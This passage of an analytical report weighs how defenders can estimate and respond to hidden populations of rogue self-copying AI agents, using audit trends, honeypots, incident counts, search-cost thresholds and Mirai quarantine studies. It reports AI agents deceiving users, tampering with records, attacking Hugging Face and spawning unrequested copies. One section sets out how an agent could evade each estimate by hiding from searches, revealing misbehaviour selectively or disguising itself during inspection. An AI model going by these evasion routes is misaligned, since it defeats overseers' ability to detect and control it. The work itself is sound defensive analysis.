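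Here t is the date of the model and t′ is the date of the audit, while m and e stand for monitoring and evasion as before. This invented example uses the formula to calculate the misbehaviour that each audit would record:

| | Year 1 audit | Year 2 audit | Year 3 audit | Year 4 audit | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 model | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4% |
| Year 2 model | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 5% |
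| Year 3 model | 1.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 6% |

Nobody would know the last column in advance. But the results for the Year 1 model are levelling off near 4%, which suggests that its true rate is about 4% and that the Year 1 audit detected about half of the misbehaviour. A company that kept using only the Year 1 audit would see the measured rate of misbehaviour fall from 2.0% to 1.2% while the true rate rose from 4% to 6%.

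In Year 4, the results for the Year 3 model are still rising, so nobody can say where they will stop. EleutherAI accepts that the estimates might arrive too slowly to help with important decisions. One response it suggests is to use older, better-understood models to develop new AI.

A levelling-off would show that newer methods are finding little more in an old model, but not that little remains, because progress in auditing might have stalled. EleutherAI's safeguard is to check that the latest audits still reveal new kinds of misbehaviour somewhere. An AI system might be able to defeat this check by controlling which misbehaviour it reveals and when. EleutherAI thinks this would be hard to sustain, which seems right for a system that auditors can test whenever they like. If all the audits share a blind spot, their findings would also level off too low, just as two search teams can both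 miss the same 5,000 agents.

Anthropic publishes scores for misaligned behaviour from Petri, an automated auditing tool. EleutherAI found that a given model's score tended to rise when Anthropic retested it with a newer version of Petri. Better detection would explain this, but the AI models that judge the results also changed each time, so some of the increase may come from stricter judging.

To look for rogue agents it has missed, an agency can keep network logs, payment records and copies of disks, and search them again whenever a better detector appears. In the wiki incident, for example, the archive of edits listed 3,103 names, but the operator's log of requests listed 7,254. Of those, 2,578 had never saved a page or even opened one for editing, so an investigator with only the archive could not have known they had been there.

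Sometimes incidents go unseen mainly because nobody has thought to look for them. The Russian news site Profile.ru, in *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026), reports that Anthropic began checking its own models after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic found its first three incidents in transcripts that already existed. An agency that deletes its logs after 90 days could not find older incidents this way.

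### Existing counts of AI agents in the wild

Public attempts to count misbehaving AI agents mostly record incidents that someone happened to notice. One of the few that actively looks for agents uses honeypots, which are decoy computers that look easy to attack. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes decoys run by Palisade Research, with techniques for telling whether an attacker is an AI agent. An early count found 6 potential AI agents among 813,202 attempts. After about three months, the count was 8 among 8,130,731, or about one in a million. By June 2026, the project's dashboard showed more than 16.6 million interactions.

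The rate of one in a million is too old to describe the internet of late 2026. It also covers only agents that attack computers more or less indiscriminately. An agent that rents its servers or chooses its targets carefully would probably never touch a decoy. An AI agent that does attack one may well be working for a human criminal.

Much larger numbers come from social media. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI problems and included an image or a link to a chat. Software reduced these to 183,420 possible reports, and a stronger AI model then scored the evidence in each. After removing duplicates, they counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to deceive people or pursue aims its user did not want. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 (4.9-fold), while the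 number of possible reports rose only 1.7-fold.

The faster growth in incidents is some evidence that misbehaviour really increased, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that wider use of agents or changes in what people report could also explain it. The Loss of Control Observatory, which continues the count, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

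Some of these incidents resemble steps towards a rogue population. In one, an agent reportedly created and launched a second agent on cloud servers, without asking its user, because it had too much work. But the first agent still belonged to a user, and the incident was counted because someone noticed it and posted about it. A rogue agent has no user to report what it does. The 1,600 incidents are therefore useful evidence about how AI systems behave in ordinary use, but almost no evidence about how many are running outside anyone's control.

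Incident databases depend even more on publicity. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) states that its counts depend on who publishes, and that a single research site supplies the largest share of its sources. It records each attack campaign once, regardless of the number of victims, and says its figures cannot be used to estimate how common incidents are. Databases also differ in what they count as one entry. The OECD's monitor covers all of the Observatory's July incidents in a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

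Applying capture–recapture to these public lists would give too high an estimate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a long-running public collection, contained only a small fraction of their 698 incidents, and an overlap that small would imply an enormous total. But the overlap is small partly because the lists cover different things. The database draws heavily on news stories, while most of the Observatory's cases in 2026 came from software developers describing problems at work. The estimate would also be of reported AI misbehaviour, which is not the population a defender is worried about.

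### How far an agent can distort each estimate

An agent that knew about these methods would find capture–recapture the easiest to defeat, because it only has to avoid both searches to be left out of the estimate. Planted tests are nearly as easy to defeat, because the agent only has to be quieter than the agents that defenders thought to plant. Estimating evasion and detection together is harder to defeat, because the agent has to know which hosts have good monitors and avoid them.

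Old records are harder for an agent to influence, because it can't change how it behaved in the past or predict every detector that defenders will invent. It could still tamper with the records, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do, so defenders need to store copies where no agent can reach them.

Random inspection gives an agent the least influence, because it cannot change which hosts are picked. The more hosts or chips it holds, the more likely inspectors are to examine one. It can still try to look harmless during an inspection, or run only on computers missing from the list inspectors draw from. Defenders can use planted agents to check for disguise, and can find out which computers the list leaves out.

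## Deciding how much to search while the question is open

An agency that can't tell whether its flat incident count hides a growing population of rogue AIs still has to set next year's budget. It can decide how much to spend on searching before the question is settled, by judging whether hidden growth is likely enough, and would be harmful enough, to justify the cost.

### When searching pays for itself

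Suppose that a year of searching costs 3 units of money and that a year of undetected growth would do 100 units of harm. Searching averts half of that harm, because searchers miss some agents and find others too late. All these figures are invented. If p is the probability of hidden growth, L the harm it would do, a the share of the harm that searching averts and c the cost of the search, then searching pays when

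p × a × L > c

Here that means p has to be above 3/50, or 6%.

In the earlier example, a flat year left the probability of hidden growth at 6.9% for a defender who expected only capable hiders, 3.7% for one who thought clumsy agents just as likely, and 0.25% for one who expected only clumsy agents. At 6.9%, searching averts 3.45 units of harm on average, slightly more than it costs. At 3.7% it averts 1.85 units and at 0.25% about 0.1, so those two defenders should stop. Other assumptions give other answers:

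| Assumption | Searching pays above | At 6.9% | At 3.7% | At 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 6% | Search | Stop | Stop |
| Searching averts all the harm | 3% | Search | Search | Stop |
| False alarms cost 1 extra unit a year | 8% | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Undetected growth does 1,000 units of harm | 0.6% | Search | Search | Stop |
| Undetected growth does 10,000 units of harm | 0.06% | Search | Search | Search |

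The result depends most on the amount of harm, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. A defender can justify any search by imagining a large enough disaster, and the same reasoning would justify measures far more damaging than a search. Defenders can make a better estimate by starting from something concrete, such as a number of chips or a sum of money, and working out what agents could do with it.

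### Starting with a cheap search

A defender can also search less without stopping. Suppose the first unit of spending averts 30 units of harm and the next two together avert another 20. The first unit is then worth spending at probabilities above 3.3%, but the next two are worth spending only above 10%. The defender at 3.7% should therefore cut the search to one unit instead of ending it. The defender at 6.9% should also cut it to one unit, even though the full search is better than none.

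A one-off search with a new kind of detector may be worth running for the information alone. Suppose a defender puts the probability of hidden growth at 3.7%. With the odds given earlier (a surprising result 80% of the time under hidden growth and 5% otherwise), the search has about a 7.8% chance of a surprise, which would raise that probability to 38%. A full year of searching would then have an expected net value of 0.38 × 50 − 3, or about 16 units. Since the chance of a surprise is only 7.8%, the defender should spend up to about 1.2 units on the one-off search, even though a year of searching isn't yet worth its 3 units.

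If the starting probability is 0.25%, the one-off search is worth nothing. Even a surprising result would raise the probability only to about 4%, which is below the 6% needed to change what the defender does.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies, and it recommends that policymakers treat reducing uncertainty as a leading goal. For rogue agents, that advice is strongest when defenders are close to changing their minds.

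### Removing what a search finds

Finding an agent prevents little harm unless someone can remove it. The best field evidence on removal comes from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), the source of the Mirai figures that Anthropic's researchers cited. The study followed 220 customers of a European internet provider whose household devices were infected with Mirai.

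Of these customers, 123 were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, who could reach only 41 approved websites and saw a page explaining how to remove the infection. It emailed the same advice to the second group and told the third group nothing for 14 days.

| What the provider did | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
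| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine clearly worked, but email made no measurable difference. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), a study of badly configured servers that attackers could exploit, found a similar pattern. Owners fixed 87% of the servers under quarantine and 76% after an email. More than half of the owners who heard nothing also fixed theirs.

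The 74% figure for customers who heard nothing probably wouldn't apply to rogue agents. Restarting a device removes Mirai, and over a third of the infections in that group disappeared from the monitoring data within an hour. But an agent that saved its files to a device's permanent storage could survive a restart.

The groups were also small. With 40 customers, the true success rate of quarantine could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. At 80%, a population that doubled every six days could survive the quarantine, whereas at the 92% used in the earlier calculation, it would have to double in less than about four days.

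Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined for Mirai in an earlier stage of the study, only 5% showed signs of reinfection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not fully explain the low rate, because vulnerable devices in their laboratory were reinfected within minutes. An agent that could find new ways in might return more often.

The biggest limitation was detection. The provider acted only on infections reported by an outside monitoring service, which on a typical day detected about a tenth of the infected hosts that a broader monitor recorded. If defenders found a tenth of rogue agents and removed 92% of those, searching would avert only about 9% of the harm. At a cost of 3 units, it would be worthwhile only if hidden growth were more than 33% likely. These defenders would gain much more from finding more agents than from removing the known ones more thoroughly.

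Quarantine by internet providers also suits only some agents. About 88% of the Mirai addresses that Çetin and colleagues recorded belonged to consumer broadband networks, and only 0.2% to hosting companies. If an agent ran on a rented server, the hosting company would have to act, and that would mean cutting off a paying customer. Even the internet provider in the study did not quarantine business customers or customers of its cheaper brand. Çetin and colleagues expect quarantine to be hard to expand because providers have little incentive, so a government that wanted it on a large scale would probably have to require it or pay for it.

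### Reducing the harm without finding anyone

Defenders can also make computers harder to take over and society better able to cope with attacks, even if they don't know how many agents exist.

After experimenting with household devices, Anthropic's researchers recommended hardening systems while preparing for a world in which self-copying agents are "here to stay". NDTV reports that they want manufacturers to ship devices with safer settings and regulators to coordinate the change, as Britain has done by outlawing default passwords on such devices. In the SIS model, hardening lowers the number of usable hosts. Halving that number from 50,000 to 25,000 would halve the steady population of agents from 10,000 to 5,000. If hardening also cut the copying rate from 0.30 to below the removal rate of 0.24, the population would die out even if defenders found agents no faster.

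The researchers also see slow replicators as an early sign of faster ones that could break into better-defended machines or steal access keys for commercial AI models. This is sensible if the slow ones come first and someone notices them. Clumsy replicators would also give defenders practice. In the LessWrong discussion of *Personality self replicators*, one participant accepted that early replicators could have benefits, such as serving as warning shots, but thought it was clearer that they would do harm.

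Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broader version of this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They favour a portfolio of defences against AI risks in general. They call resilience the most neglected part and say it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that well-behaved models and restricted access will be enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats resilience as something society can build by getting better at a repeated cycle of adapting to AI.

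In the search calculation, resilience lowers L, the harm that undetected growth would do. If backups and faster repairs cut L from 100 units to 50, searching is worthwhile only if the probability of rogue agents is above 12%, so even the defender at 6.9% can stop. Backups also protect against criminals and ordinary failures, so resilience is useful even if there are no rogue agents. Suppose it costs 4 units a year and halves the harm from rogue agents. At a probability of 3.7%, it prevents only 1.85 units of expected harm from rogue agents, but it is worth buying if it also prevents at least 2.15 units from other causes.

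For a defender who doubts that rogue agents exist, this makes resilience a better choice than searching. Resilience is less convincing as a complete answer to hidden growth, because backups can restore a hospital's records after an attack but can't stop an agent from accumulating money and chips. A population of agents that grows for long enough may do more harm than any backup can repair.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much more pessimistic. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Byrnes argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and defenders may lack resources. Better cybersecurity, global coordination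 and resilience seem unlikely to solve this. The remaining options Byrnes considers are extreme, such as forcibly stopping anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that humans could no longer correct.

The problem of trust already has a legal version. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI obeying its owners must also obey the law, because its owners would be liable for its actions. A defensive AI might therefore have no right to enter a stranger's computer to remove a rogue agent, while the rogue agent would ignore such legal limits.

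Byrnes's argument concerns AI that could take over the world. It applies less well to agents that can barely pay for their own servers, against which patches and quarantine plausibly work. Even if Byrnes is right, a search that averted only 10% of a harm of 10,000 units would still be worthwhile if the probability of hidden growth were above 0.3%. Byrnes's pessimism mainly strengthens the case for preventing escapes and finding agents while they are still weak.

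*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* also puts more weight on prevention, arguing that known methods of control would have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. It says AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and calls for research into better controls, practical tools based on that research, and changes within companies so that staff use them. These measures would be especially effective if a rogue population persisted only because new agents kept escaping.

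### What drastic measures would cost

Some options would do so much damage that they make sense only in an emergency. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer examined three ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world, choosing options that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice:

- Releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one. *How to kill a rogue AI* describes one form of this as "digital vermin", programs that would spread and modify themselves.
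- Shutting down the internet worldwide.
- Exploding a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below.

*How to kill a rogue AI* lists them in this order because each would arguably do more collateral damage than the one before. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of them reliable. The measures could provoke nuclear retaliation, and a complete internet shutdown would be nearly impossible without devastating the economy. Defenders could also lose control of the self-modifying programs they release and create another rogue population.

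Drastic measures also work poorly against agents that hide, as the players in the Washington exercise from *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* found after their worldwide shutdown. A defender who orders a shutdown because they suspect a small hidden population would therefore face all the disruption it causes and might still miss the agents that matter most.

*AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic policies based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. The warning is about AI policy in general, but it applies more strongly to policies against a rogue population that may not exist. Some preparation for drastic action is still harmless. Reserves of food and medicine, and power grids that can run without the internet, would make a shutdown less deadly if a government ever needed one, and would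 also help in other disasters.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

If a flat count can hide growth, an agency needs other reasons to step up its response. It should choose them before anything happens, when nobody is frightened or defending a budget. The evidence it should require depends on what it plans to do:

| Response | Cost | Harm averted | Worth it above | Bayes factor needed from 3.7% | Bayes factor needed from 0.25% |
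|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of searching | 3 | 50 | 6% | 1.7 | 25 |
| An emergency search with widespread quarantine | 30 | 80 | 37.5% | 16 | 240 |
| Shutting down much of the internet | 1,000 | 80 | Never | None is enough | None is enough |

(Costs and harm averted are in the same invented units as before.)

If the probability of hidden growth is 3.7%, a finding 1.7 times as likely with hidden growth as without it is enough to justify a search. The emergency response requires evidence nearly ten times stronger. No evidence of hidden growth can justify the shutdown while the harm at stake is 100 units, because the shutdown would do more harm than it could prevent. If the harm at stake were 10,000 units and a shutdown would avert 80% of it, the shutdown could be worthwhile, but only if the probability of hidden growth were above 12.5%.

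An agency could agree to widen its search if any of the following happened:

- A random inspection or a new detector finds agents that the existing monitors had missed.
- A captured agent's records show payments to, or messages from, copies that investigators can't identify.
- A test shows that a small, openly published model can spread across household devices without help.
- A developer discovers that an agent has escaped and can't establish where its copies went.
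- The incident count suddenly rises or falls when neither the monitors nor the number of analysts has changed.

Unlike the others, the test result shows only what agents could do. It should still change the decision by raising the starting probability. Large unexplained file transfers are another possible trigger, although watching for them would miss agents that move only their text files.

Investigators also need to know who was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior US security officials responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution was a key need because it shaped how other countries would respond. A government that mistook rogue agents for another country's hackers could retaliate against the wrong target, and one that made the opposite mistake might leave a hostile state's operation running. An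 agency should therefore pay for some forensic work on ordinary incidents, even in years when it cuts back its search.

### Keeping the ability to search through quiet years

A steady incident count alone is a poor reason to cut a search budget. Random inspections that find nothing are a better reason, provided that the inspectors also found most of the test agents planted among the hosts. A new detector that finds nothing the old ones missed is also a better reason.

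Even good evidence that there is no hidden population goes out of date. Suppose a new one has a 2% chance of starting to grow each year, and the incident count provides no further information. A defender who stops searching when the probability of a hidden population is 3.7% will be back above the 6% threshold in a little over a year. If a one-off search had found nothing surprising and cut the probability to 0.8%, it would take almost three years. An agency that decides to stop should therefore set a date for the next search, and bring it forward if AI systems get much better at copying or hiding themselves.

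Staying prepared is difficult because people see nothing happen whether a defence is working or the threat was never real. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* describes how governments have neglected pandemic preparation for this reason. Since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have recommended better preparation, but governments never carried out most of their recommendations. A 2019 report estimated that adequate preparation would cost only $1–2 per person per year in most countries, yet even after COVID-19 governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. The essay attributes this to voters, who seem to reward politicians for spending on relief but not on prevention.

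A team that only looks for rogue agents would be easy to cut after five quiet years. It would be safer to give the work to people who also investigate botnets, fraud and stolen computing power, since they would have plenty of other work in quiet years and would use many of the same tools. Similarly, the internet provider in the Mirai study already had a quarantine system for infected computers, so when Mirai appeared, it only had to add reports of infected household devices.

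Regular tests with planted agents would keep searchers in practice and show whether they were getting worse. Agencies could also decide in advance who may inspect a rented server, disconnect a household device or freeze an account, and how an innocent owner can get it back. The provider in the study let customers release themselves from quarantine by submitting a form describing how they had fixed the problem, and removed that option only after two further quarantines within 30 days. This reduced the trouble false alarms caused honest customers, but a rogue agent could submit the form too, so defenders would need to check afterwards that the agent was gone.
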